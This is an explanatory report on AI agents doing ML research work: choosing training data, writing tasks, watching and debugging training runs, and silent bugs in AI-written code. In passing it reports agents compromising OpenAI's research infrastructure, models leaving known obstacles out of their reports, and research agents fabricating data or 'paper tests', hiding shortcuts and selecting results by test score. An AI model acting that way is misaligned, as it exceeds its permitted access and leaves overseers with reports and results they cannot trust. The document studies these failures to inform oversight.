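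Both scores come from older agents, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) also found errors in ELT-Bench that counted against agents, so the ELT-Bench score was too low even for the agents tested.

Missing information is a common cause of failure. Task descriptions often leave out how the infrastructure works or how the data is organised. According to *kRAIG* (2026), general-purpose agents then have to guess, run into repeated execution errors and produce invalid pipelines. The work also continues after the code is written. *DataClawEval* (2026) describes it as including debugging failed jobs and validating production workflows.

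Agents are far more dependable when someone has prepared the environment. Kang and colleagues gave their agents a task brief, a starter script and ready-made commands for checking, training and evaluation. Excluding outside incidents, fewer than 10 of more than 500 rounds crashed.

### Agents against human recipes

In their main experiment, Kang and colleagues had agents choose 10,000 of the image examples without rewriting any. Each agent had ten attempts and saw the benchmark scores after each one.

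| Method of choosing | Average score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of ten runs | 31.9 | 37% |
| ICONS, a published method | 33.3 | 54% |
| LESS, a published method | 33.6 | 58% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |
| Claude Code, told to adapt published methods | 34.0 | 63% |

The agents matched the human recipes, partly because of how they were scored. Each agent's result is the best of its ten attempts, measured on the same benchmarks that guided those attempts. Even the best of ten random selections scored 32.5.

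Left to themselves, agents explored little. Only 27% of Claude Code's attempts used a new kind of method, while most of the others adjusted how much data came from each source or changed a length limit. Giving the agent a list of strategies did not raise its best score, but requiring it to adapt a published method on every attempt raised it to 34.9, more than ICONS achieved with ten times as many examples. The best run picked examples on which the model had a high loss but left out those with the highest loss, which were probably incoherent. Another strict rule, that every change must cite evidence, lowered the average score to 32.9. The people who write an agent's instructions therefore still strongly influence the result.

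The AutoData agent built by Meng and colleagues writes a program that selects about 2.6% of a 400-billion-token pretraining dataset, trains a small model on part of the selection, and then revises the program. Its best programs beat three human-designed methods at every model size tested, but random selection did about as well. For the largest model, the error in predicting unseen text was 0.7055 bits per byte with random selection, 0.7064 with the better agent program, and 0.7124 with the best human-designed method.

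People had already filtered this dataset, which left little junk to remove. The unseen text also came from the same dataset, which favours a random sample. On 22 separate tasks, the agent's program scored 0.273 and random selection 0.261, but the gap was no larger than the variation between runs.

Agents can also follow a good result with worse ones. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had four agents design fine-tuning data for six benchmarks, with the rest of the training setup fixed. In 58% of the 24 agent-benchmark pairs, a later dataset beat the agent's first valid one. But when agents continued past their best result, the last dataset was worse than the best 78% of the time. Some decline is inevitable because no attempt can beat the best one, but researchers should save every version instead of taking the last.

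Improving several abilities at once is harder still. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose training data for maths, code, science, medicine and finance together, then tested the models on questions the agents had not seen. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, with an average gain of 2.3 points. On one model, it raised medicine scores by 14.8 points and code scores by 12.6, but maths scores fell by 4.3. The study did not include a human recipe for comparison.

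### Writing new training tasks

Some training data consists of tasks for a model to attempt, each with a program that checks the answer. Data teams read records of a model's attempts, look for weaknesses and write tasks that target them. A task is useful only if the model solves it sometimes but not always.

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on creating tasks that a target model would solve one to four times in six tries. With 45 minutes per task, only 15–25% of the agents' tasks qualified, and no agent scored above 20 out of 100 overall. With 180 minutes, Kimi K3's score rose from 18 to 54 because it had more time to test drafts on the target model and revise them. Each usable task cost about $12 at either time limit, not counting the target model's runs.

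In 45-minute sessions, Kimi K3 wrote about five tasks for each usable one. People may not need to do much checking, because a program can run the target model and discard tasks of the wrong difficulty. An AI judge rated 90% of Kimi K3's remaining tasks as sound, but only 5 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 12. A person would have to spot the defects, such as tasks that merely restate the original. Luo and colleagues did not measure how long people take to write such tasks, so the speedup is unknown.

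### Bias and leaked test questions

A filter can shrink a group's share of the data without anyone intending it. Suppose 1% of pages are in a certain dialect, and a filter keeps 9% of all pages but only 3% of the pages in that dialect. The dialect's share falls to 0.33%. FineWeb-Edu, a filtered subset of FineWeb, has a larger share of text on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues also found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting tweets in African American English.

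Some of the bias is toward a particular writing style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. Three popular classifiers gave the new versions higher scores on average, and 5–7% of pages that had failed the filter now passed. The bias may come partly from the large model that grades the classifiers' training data. On 100 pages, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower than that model's on the 0-to-5 scale. The researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

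Filters can also concentrate test questions that have leaked into web data. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 benchmark questions with their answers among almost 100,000 web pages. The classifier used to build DCLM, a widely used dataset, ranked all the hidden questions from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. If a team keeps only that 5%, any leaked question in it becomes about 20 times as common in the training data as in the crawl.

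OLMo-2's training data, which includes DCLM, contains exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions, compared with 1% for OLMo-1. Some matches are only generic phrases, and the two datasets differ in other ways. But how a classifier is trained to judge quality seems to matter, since one trained to judge general accuracy, clarity and usefulness did not rank the hidden questions much higher.

Programs can find copied benchmark questions by searching for shared runs of words. *FLUX* (2026) searched 62 million documents this way and flagged 243. A match does not always reveal an answer. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), FineWeb-Edu had the most overlap with three benchmarks, but the overlap consisted of shared passages. The search can also miss a question that has been thoroughly reworded.

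### What people still decide

People still define what counts as quality. Penedo and colleagues told Llama to focus on school-level knowledge to keep it from favouring highly technical pages. For a German dataset, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) defined coherence and information value separately and trained a classifier for each, plus one for educational quality. A small hand-labelled sample can then show which model grades best. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 50 texts labelled by hand and 50 translated ones that already had scores.

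Even if an agent runs the search for a mixture, a person also has to decide whether a gain of 12.6 points in code justifies giving up 4.3 in maths. Similarly, a model can grade the problems in the researcher's arithmetic experiment by difficulty, but she has to decide whether "hard" means longer numbers, more steps or more frequent mistakes.

Reading samples is still useful because a step that seems sensible can make the data worse. Penedo and colleagues at first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which deleted about 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In a test on one old snapshot, models trained on the text they had kept did worse than models trained on the text they had deleted. Looking at the pages confirmed the problem, as the kept text had more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting.

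## Can agents launch experiments, watch training runs and debug failures?

Chan and colleagues note that once the data and code are ready, running an experiment can be as simple as running the code. Large experiments are harder because researchers have to spread them across many machines and watch for signs of failure. They often rely on rules of thumb and intervene during the run.

Most research groups share a cluster, a set of connected machines with GPUs. A researcher submits a job to a scheduler, stating how many GPUs it needs and for how long, and the job waits in a queue until those GPUs are free. While the job runs, it writes a log and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and anything else it needs to resume after a crash.

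A rising loss in the log may mean that training has become unstable, and the gradients often grow sharply at the same time. A drop in examples processed per second may mean that a machine or the data loader is slow. GPU memory use and error counts can reveal other faults.

Eight 12-minute checks in one night would take a person 96 minutes. EconoTimes reports a 79% monitoring success rate for OpenAI. If an agent handles that share of the checks, and briefing and review take 30 minutes in total, it saves about 46 minutes.

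But few researchers would get up eight times in a night, so the larger benefit is often the machine time saved. If a job on 512 GPUs crashes at 1 a.m. and nobody notices until 8, the idle machines cost $7,168 at a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour, compared with $14 for the same delay on one GPU.

### An agent's loop for one sweep

The researcher's arithmetic sweep has 30 runs, five seeds for each combination of learning rate and ordering. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.) She could give an agent these rules:

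| Stage | What the agent reads | What it may do alone | When it calls her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The configuration file and the training code | Do one short test run | The file and her written plan disagree |
| Launch | The queue and the free disk space | Submit the 30 jobs | The sweep would exceed its GPU budget |
| Every 15 minutes | Losses, processing speed, GPU errors | Record problems, move a job off a faulty machine | Several runs fail in the same way |
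| After a crash | The error message and the last checkpoint | Resume once with identical settings | The job crashes again |
| At the end | All 30 results, including failures | Draw plots and list every restart | Any run is missing or had different settings |

An agent has to distinguish a crash from a bad result. It can safely resume a job that stopped because a machine lost power, but if the training loss climbs and never recovers, the run has diverged, which is a finding about the run's settings.

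Suppose that at the highest learning rate, four of the five runs with ordered examples reach 70% accuracy and the fifth diverges and ends at 20%, for an average of 60%. All five runs with shuffled examples reach 66%. An agent that treats the divergence as a crash might repeat that run with a new seed and get 70%. Ordering the examples would then appear to raise accuracy by 4 points instead of lowering it by 6. The researcher may have a good reason to exclude diverged runs, but she should set the rule before she sees the results and apply it to both orderings.

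She also has to decide how easily the agent should raise an alarm. Checking 30 runs every 15 minutes for ten hours makes 1,200 checks. With a false alarm rate of 1%, she would get about 12 false alarms a night. If the agent waits for two bad readings in a row, and the errors are independent, she would get one roughly every nine nights. In practice a misleading reading may persist, which would make the improvement smaller. She would also learn of real faults 15 minutes later.

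### An agent's loop for one loss spike

Suppose one run is to last 20,000 steps. Its loss has been falling smoothly, but at step 12,400 it jumps from 2.1 to 6.8. The last checkpoint is from step 12,000. An agent could investigate as follows:

1. Read the loss, gradient size, learning rate and hardware errors around the spike. Wait 50 steps to see whether the loss returns to its old level, since one odd batch can raise it briefly.
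2. Save a copy of the current state and of the batch at step 12,400.
3. On a spare GPU, replay the run from step 12,000 with the same data, seed and settings. If the spike returns at the same step, suspect the data or the settings. If it doesn't, suspect the hardware or a calculation that varies slightly each time.
4. If the spike returns, replay twice more with one change each time. Leave out the suspect batch in one replay and lower the learning rate in the other.
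5. Report the results and the possible fixes to the researcher.

Both changes in step 4 might remove the spike. A lower learning rate can make a model less sensitive to a corrupted batch without fixing the batch, so a smooth curve does not prove that the agent has found the cause. The agent still has to look at the data, where it might find that a failed filter let through an "easy" addition problem with 400 digits.

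The agent can do all of this without permission because it works on copies, but it should ask before changing the real run. If the researcher lowers the learning rate in the ordered run from step 12,000 onwards and that run later beats the shuffled one by two points, she can't tell whether the order or the learning rate made the difference. She would need to make the same change at the same step in the shuffled run, or restart both from the beginning.

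Instructions alone may not keep an agent within such limits. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used for training, and restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, of its latest models intended for release. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new rules. An agent that watches runs needs permission to read logs, but not to change the scoring code or other people's jobs.

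### Experiment loops that run for hours

Agents can also choose the next experiment themselves and continue until they run out of time or ideas. In a well-known example, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026), an agent repeatedly modifies training code and runs the result. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system built on ordinary coding agents.

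The researcher first supplies a question, a way to evaluate answers, the available tools and any earlier work. The agent asks about unclear points and writes a plan, which the researcher approves. The agent then implements an idea, tests it, records the outcome in a report, updates a to-do list and moves on to the next experiment. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine. Automatic checks can run after each edit or experiment.

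More than eight hours into one session, the agent was managing six training runs at once. It had scheduled three checks, with waits of 45, 60 and 90 minutes, and used no tokens while it waited. In the longest session, which lasted over 20 hours, the agent sent experiments to several machines without human intervention.

Zimmer and colleagues give the agent ten "commandments", one of which is to change one variable per experiment. The 30-run sweep varies three settings but is compatible with this rule because it includes every combination, so each ordered run can be compared with a shuffled run that has the same learning rate and seed. A loop that changes the order and the learning rate together, and keeps the change if the score improves, doesn't allow this comparison.

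Another rule is to evaluate ideas in stages, from a quick sanity check to a full benchmark. Suppose an agent has 20 ideas, a full test takes ten GPU-hours and a quick one takes half a GPU-hour. Fully testing every idea would take 200 GPU-hours, while quick tests of all 20 and full tests of the best four would take 50. This works only if the quick test ranks ideas well, since some changes that help late in training show no benefit early on.

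Long sessions also leave work for people, who have to read the report, redirect the agent and check the results. The agent may pursue a poor direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail. Zimmer and colleagues call the human work non-trivial but don't report how long it takes in their general account of the system. A 20-hour session therefore isn't evidence that a researcher saved 20 hours, especially since she might have rejected half of the experiments before running them.

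Anthropic published a stronger demonstration in April 2026. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings with one another. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between two reference points:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

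The gap runs from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%. If the two ends of the gap were 60% and 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' would be 79.4%.

The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per hour. If each of the two people worked a 40-hour week, they spent about 80 hours, a tenth as long as the agents. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is a large part of the work when nobody has yet decided what success means. Anthropic doesn't say how long that took, so the project shows that agents can find a better solution, but it can't be used to calculate a speedup.

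OpenAI tests each new model on a smaller loop. In its NanoGPT test, an agent with one H100 GPU adjusts a small model's training code and settings so that the small model reaches a target score sooner. The agent is graded on the fraction of training time it removes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, lists the best human solution at 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success on this test does not show that a model could design and operate training runs at the largest scale.

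### Tracing crashes at Anthropic

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that AI could help monitor and troubleshoot training runs but that data on its effectiveness "remains limited". More data has appeared since, but nearly all of it comes from AI companies, and none of it compares people monitoring the same runs with and without agents. The evidence on debugging is better.

A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found the obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix.

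Anthropic's estimate for this work is two to three days, or 16 to 24 hours if a day means eight working hours. Claude took about two hours, so it was 8 to 12 times as fast. The engineer's speedup would be higher if they did other work for part of those two hours. Anthropic's estimate is also uncertain, because a company with tens of thousands of failing jobs might have put several engineers on the problem at once.

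The request was vague, but the crash was well suited to an agent because Claude could reproduce it and each test clearly showed whether the job had failed. Testing settings one at a time is tedious for a person but easy for an agent. With 40 candidate settings and three minutes per test, trying them all would take two hours. A person might instead switch off half the settings at once and find the cause in about six tests, but that can mislead if the crash depends on two settings in different halves.

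Anthropic chose this incident as an example, so it doesn't show how such attempts usually go. Claude's success rate on such open-ended tasks had reached 76% by May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

### Fewer requests for human help at OpenAI

Support posts and office-hours attendance have dropped at OpenAI, which suggests that agents now solve many problems researchers used to take to other teams. OpenAI's staff also say that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure.

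Support staff could save a much smaller share of their time than the drop in posts suggests, because agents probably answer the easy questions first. Suppose a channel gets 100 questions a week, of which 70 take ten minutes each and 30 take an hour. If agents answer 60 of the easy ones, the number of posts falls by 60%, but the time staff spend answering falls only 24%, from 2,500 minutes to 1,900. OpenAI's count of posts doesn't show whether agents answer only easy questions or also solve hard problems.

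Some researchers may get help faster even if support staff save no time. For example, they may have used to wait three hours for an answer that took ten minutes to give. A count of posts would not capture this benefit either.

Relying on agents can also reduce contact between colleagues. An Anthropic employee said that small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running, keep people aware of each other. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, but the employee called each request "a lost bid for human collaboration". Infrastructure teams can also learn from support questions which parts of their systems confuse people. If agents work around the same fault for 50 researchers without reporting it, the team may never hear about it.

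### Tests built from OpenAI's own bugs

OpenAI has also tested debugging more directly with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test built from problems that had delayed its own teams. It still included the test in the GPT-5.2 system card in December 2025, but dropped it in 2026 after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions.

That flaw makes any score on the test hard to interpret. If 8 of 20 problems were impossible, for example, an agent that solved half of the solvable ones would score only 30%, and a perfect agent would score 60%.

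The replacement is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that originally took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. The test also includes six tasks in which a model must rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September 2026, equivalent to 32 of 41. This is probably the best public evidence on how well agents debug research code, though it leaves out bugs whose cause nobody ever found.

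OpenAI considers debugging an early sign of wider research ability because many bugs require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure. Astra's score was still below the company's indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level that calls for stronger safeguards. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI judged in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level overall. Its debugging may have improved too, but the judgement rests on several tests and doesn't establish this.

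An agent that scores 78% could save much less than 78% of debugging time if the bugs it fails to solve are the slowest ones. Suppose 32 of the bugs would take a researcher 4 hours each and the other 9 would take 24 hours each, for a total of 344 hours. If the agent solves only the quick ones, she still has 216 hours of work. Briefing the agent and checking its answers adds half an hour per bug, or 20.5 hours in all, so her speedup is 344/236.5, or about 1.5. It would be about 3.6 if the agent's success did not depend on difficulty. OpenAI says that difficult bugs remain only partly solved, so the true speedup could be closer to 1.5.

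A wrong diagnosis can also waste more time than no diagnosis. If an agent wrongly blames a faulty machine and the researcher spends a day moving jobs, that day offsets some of the time the agent saves. She can reduce this risk by asking the agent to demonstrate the cause, as in Anthropic's case, where Claude could turn the crash on and off by changing the flag it had blamed.

### A restart that hides the fault

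An agent can appear to fix a run while making the experiment worse. Suppose the run with ordered arithmetic problems crashes at step 12,000 of 20,000. The agent loads the checkpoint and resumes, but the checkpoint doesn't record how far the program had read through the data. The remaining 8,000 steps therefore start again from the easiest problems, so the model trains on the easiest 40% twice and never reaches the hardest 40%.

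The usual signals would not reveal this. The loss would fall after the restart because the problems had become easier, and the run would finish on time. The researcher might conclude that ordering the examples does not help with hard arithmetic, even though the model had never been trained on any hard problems.

She could guard against this by having the program log the number of each batch and requiring the agent to confirm that step 12,001 uses batch 12,001. She could also interrupt a short test run on purpose. If she trains one copy for 200 steps without a break and another with a restart at step 100, the two should end with nearly the same parameters. This takes minutes and lets her check the restart before a real crash.

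Repeated restarts can also hide a fault in a machine. If one GPU crashes every six hours and an agent resumes the job within five minutes, the run loses little time and nobody has a strong reason to investigate. But the GPU may be producing wrong numbers between crashes. An agent should count restarts by machine and by error message, and alert a person when either count passes a limit.

All of this depends on agents reporting their work honestly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol model were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An agent monitoring a training run might omit a second failed restart or a changed setting that explains a result. It is safer to have the cluster's scheduler record these events automatically than to rely on the agent's summary.

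Delegating a lot of debugging may also make it harder for people to take over. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". A researcher who hasn't read the logs for a month will need longer to understand an urgent problem when an agent alerts her to it.

### Why is stopping a run harder than watching it?

Watching a run mostly means comparing numbers with what someone expected. If an agent raises a false alarm, a person loses ten minutes, and both false alarms and missed problems usually come to light within days. Deciding whether to stop an expensive run has higher stakes and depends on facts that are not in the log.

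Suppose a run has cost $400,000 so far and needs another $600,000. Its loss is falling more slowly than planned. A successful model would be worth $1.5 million to the company, and a failed one nothing. If *q* is the probability of success, then

expected gain from continuing = q × 1,500,000 − 600,000

Continuing breaks even at q = 0.4. It gains $150,000 on average at 0.5 and loses the same amount at 0.3. The $400,000 already spent shouldn't affect the decision. An agent might describe the loss curve perfectly and still be unable to tell whether q is 0.3 or 0.5. The $1.5 million is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what else the company could train and how soon it needs the model.

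A third option is often to wait. Suppose q is 0.4 and another day of training, costing $50,000, would show for certain whether the run will succeed. The company could then stop if the run was going to fail, and spend the remaining $550,000 if it was going to succeed. The expected gain would be 0.4 × (1,500,000 − 550,000) − 50,000 = $330,000, compared with zero for deciding now. A real loss curve is never that conclusive, so waiting is worth less than this, but its value explains why a sensible researcher may keep watching a run that looks bad.

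At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up or pause systems. Agents have little chance to learn from such decisions, because once somebody stops a run, nobody finds out whether it would have recovered. Large runs are also rare, so even a company that recorded every decision would have few examples for judging an agent's advice.

Researchers can collect that evidence on small runs. If an agent wants to stop 50 unpromising runs in a sweep, the researcher can pick five at random and let them finish. If two of the five end up among the best in the sweep, the agent's stopping rule is too strict. If none do, she has some support for using the rule on other small runs, but the evidence is weak. Even if one in five of the stopped runs would have been good, a random sample of five would include none of them about a third of the time.

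## How often is AI-written ML code wrong without showing it?

Many mistakes in machine learning code never cause a crash, such as a restart that repeats the easiest data. Training can often reduce a model's loss even when part of the code is faulty. The result may be a usable model that is worse than it should be, or a test score that is too high.

Researchers can rarely detect the mistake from the score, because they don't know what the correct program would have scored. If the researcher's ordered examples lead to 68% accuracy and shuffled ones to 66%, the two-point difference could come from the ordering, chance or a bug.

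*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026), which describes Amazon's system for checking training code, reports an extreme case. While loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one framework swapped the rows and columns of certain weight matrices. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched and nothing crashed. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have done better, with a loss of about 12.2. The loss still fell during training, and the run passed Amazon's checks for stable training.

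Other errors barely affect the loss curve. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. A bug clipped the gradients of some layers on only one GPU, so copies of those layers on different GPUs slowly drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and BLOOM's team noticed the bug only after 10 days, while investigating another error. In a small reproduction, merging the mismatched copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

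### Six silent errors

All six of these errors could occur in the arithmetic experiment or a similar project.

Test data can leak into training. Suppose the researcher makes five versions of each problem to get more data, and then splits them at random:

```
versions = [reword(p, i) for p in problems for i in range(5)]
train, test = random_split(versions, test_share=0.2)
```

A test problem is new to the model only if its other four versions are also in the test set, which happens about 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. The model can therefore score well by memorizing answers. Splitting the problems before rewording them prevents this.

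A program may average the loss over padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a common length:

```
losses = token_loss(outputs, targets)     # 0 for padding
loss = sum(losses) / count_all(losses)    # should count real tokens only
```

Suppose she pads every problem to 100 tokens, and the easiest problems have 10 real tokens while the hardest have 90. If the true loss is 2 per token, the reported loss is 0.2 for a batch of the easiest problems and 1.8 for a batch of the hardest. Shuffled batches contain a similar mix of problems, so the error stays about the same throughout that run. In the ordered run, the training signal is far too weak at first and grows as the problems get longer. This distorts the comparison she wants to make, although some training methods rescale gradients, which would reduce the effect.

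A mask, which marks the tokens a program should use, can be wrong by one position. A chat model should learn from every token in its reply, including the one that ends it:

```
loss_mask[reply_start : reply_end] = 1    # should be reply_end + 1
```

If the training mask selects the reply with a Python slice ending at `reply_end`, it leaves out the token at that position, so the model never learns to stop. Wen and colleagues found a mask with this effect in training code for GLM-5.3-Flash. Another mask, the causal mask, hides later tokens while the model predicts the next one. If it is off by one, the model can see the token it is supposed to predict, and its loss looks impressively low.

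An evaluation may run in training mode. Many models use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but should be inactive during evaluation:

```
model.train()
for batch in train: update(model, batch)
accuracy = score(model, test)             # model.eval() is missing
```

The score is usually too low, and it changes each time she repeats the evaluation. If she compares her model with one that has no dropout, only hers loses points.

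A comparison can also be unfair because the new method gets more tuning than the baseline, even if every line does what its author intended:

```
new      = max(score(ordered, lr) for lr in [0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001])
baseline = score(shuffled, lr=0.001)
```

Suppose neither the ordering nor the learning rate matters, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of three runs will be about 0.85 points above average, so ordering will seem to help.

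Finally, a fallback can swallow an error and substitute dummy data:

```
try:
    problems = load("arithmetic.json")
except:
    problems = make_random_problems(1000)
```

If someone moves the file, the experiment keeps running on invented problems. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that coding agents may insert fabricated inputs or dummy functions that pass a test without doing the work. They call these "paper tests". Some kernels passed gamed speed tests in a similar way.

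### Measured rates

The closest we have to a rate for new research code is the ResearchCodeBench estimate given earlier, that about 37% of the best model's attempts ran but were wrong. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 errors in code from seven language models, the largest collection so far, but it can't provide such a rate because every error either stopped the code from compiling or was raised when it ran. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) also checked the output of code for ordinary programming tasks. It found that functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, were the most common kind and syntax errors the rarest. Models were already good at writing valid code two years ago, so the remaining errors were harder to see.

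In the TPU migrations by Sun and colleagues, 37% of attempts failed without an error message, though many of those programs were very slow rather than incorrect.

The most careful audit of whole experiments is an older paper, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research from idea to paper. To detect cheating with test data, it used an invented classification task with 20% or 30% of the test labels secretly flipped. A system that had not seen the test labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively, so a much higher score would suggest that it had.

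Neither system peeked at the test data. But in 2 of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, the researchers found that it had evaluated on only part of the data or had made up a dataset, and neither resulting paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 took similar shortcuts in at least five runs, and its papers sometimes didn't mention them. In one log, Agent Laboratory recorded that it had invented data to speed up training, which its paper left out.

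Both systems also chose which experiments to report partly by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took five experiments ranked from best to worst and reversed only their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both systems still tended to pick the experiment with the highest test score. As in the unfair tuning example, the best of many scores is partly luck, so the published number can be too high even if the code of each experiment is flawless.

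Some choices had no scientific basis. When Agent Laboratory had to pick datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, even though the researchers shuffled the list each time. These systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current agents. But better models alone won't fix selection by test score if the software around them still shows them the test results.

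### How do people compare?

People have made the same mistakes for years. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors from bug reports, forums and industry accounts, and traced 32% to users' code and 32% to training frameworks. One user had left out the line that clears old gradients before each step. Jiang and colleagues also mention BloombergGPT, a finance model whose team applied weight decay (which shrinks parameters during training) to parameters that should have been exempt.

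A 2023 study cited by Wen and colleagues found that 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks gave wrong results without a crash. On ResearchCodeBench, 58.6% of errors in AI-written code were of this kind. These figures don't show that AI is more than twice as prone to silent errors, because the developers' own testing had missed the framework bugs, while the benchmark counts errors in unchecked code. The sample of fixed bugs also leaves out many silent ones, since developers can't fix a bug until someone notices it.

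Amazon's results suggest how many errors are silent. Wen and colleagues checked three training frameworks and five newly released models and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. An agent ran the checks, a second agent rebuilt each finding from the raw records, and a person confirmed it. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. The silent share of 52% is about twice the share among fixed bugs, although new models probably expose more bugs than established ones.

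Leakage is common in published research too. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found it in 57% of the papers it examined on language models in computer security. It also found that, for models that look for vulnerable code, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised the F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms) by 0.08 to 0.11, which is easily enough to make a useless method look like an advance.

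Luo and colleagues found no peeking in their audit of AI systems, but they gave the systems a small invented dataset that was already split into training and test sets, which removes most ways to leak data by accident. The result therefore doesn't show that AI systems are more careful than people. A fair comparison would give both the same raw data and have the same judges inspect their experiments.

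### Understanding code that AI wrote

Someone who knows the code well has the best chance of spotting a silent error, and using AI seems to weaken that knowledge. In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested 69 people (47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers). Each person did one task with AI and another without, with up to 75 minutes per task. The tasks were ordinary Java or Python programming, such as adding features to the game Snake.

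Reviewers ran and read the code, and gave points for each feature that worked. Median completeness rose from 35 out of 100 without AI to 84 with it. Participants then answered questions about their own code. OpenAI's o1 model had written the questions, and the researchers had screened them. The median share of correct answers fell from 100% without AI to 87.5% with it. After adjusting for the task and the person, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points.

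That is a modest loss for more than twice as much working code, but the result for one task was more worrying than the average. When master's students had to write a set of tests from scratch, median completeness rose from 42.5 to 100, while the average share of correct answers fell from 93% to 55%. Only about a dozen students took part in this comparison, but tests are a main defence against silent errors, and a researcher who doesn't understand her tests can't tell which errors they miss.

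The questions measured understanding, so the experiment doesn't show that people using AI overlooked more errors. An Anthropic experiment had similar results. People who coded with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier, though those who asked the AI follow-up questions or requested explanations tended to remember more.

### Cheap checks before a long run

A defect that passes all existing checks takes code inspection, reasoning or targeted tests to find, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee coding agents, points out. The researcher can run several targeted tests on a small model before she commits to 30 training runs:

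| Check | What she does | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Overfit one batch | Train on eight problems until the model knows them by heart | Parameters that never update, inputs that don't reach the model |
| Shuffle the answers | Give each original problem another problem's answer, then run the whole pipeline | Leaked test data, a mask that reveals the answer |
| Known starting loss | Compare an untrained model's loss with the value for random guessing | Loss averaged over padding |
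| Method against itself | Use shuffled data for both the "new" method and the baseline | Unequal tuning |
| Repeated evaluation | Score the same model twice on the same data | Dropout left on |
| Missing file | Rename the data file and check that the program stops | A fallback to dummy data |

Overfitting one batch is a good first test because it takes minutes, but it doesn't detect leakage. A program that leaks the answers to the model would pass especially easily.

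For the shuffled-answer test, she has to shuffle the answers before she makes the five versions of each problem, so that all five share the same wrong answer. A pipeline without leakage should then do no better than chance, since the answers no longer follow from the problems. If the model scores 60%, it must have seen those wrong answers during training or have access to them during the test.

The starting loss is a simple test because its correct value is known in advance. A model that chooses among 13 symbols and hasn't learned anything yet should have a loss near ln 13, or 2.56. If half of each batch is padding and the program wrongly counts it when averaging the loss, the result will be about 1.28.

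None of these checks would reveal that the model never learned to end its replies. She could discover this by generating a few replies or by comparing the mask with a trusted one, as Amazon's system does.

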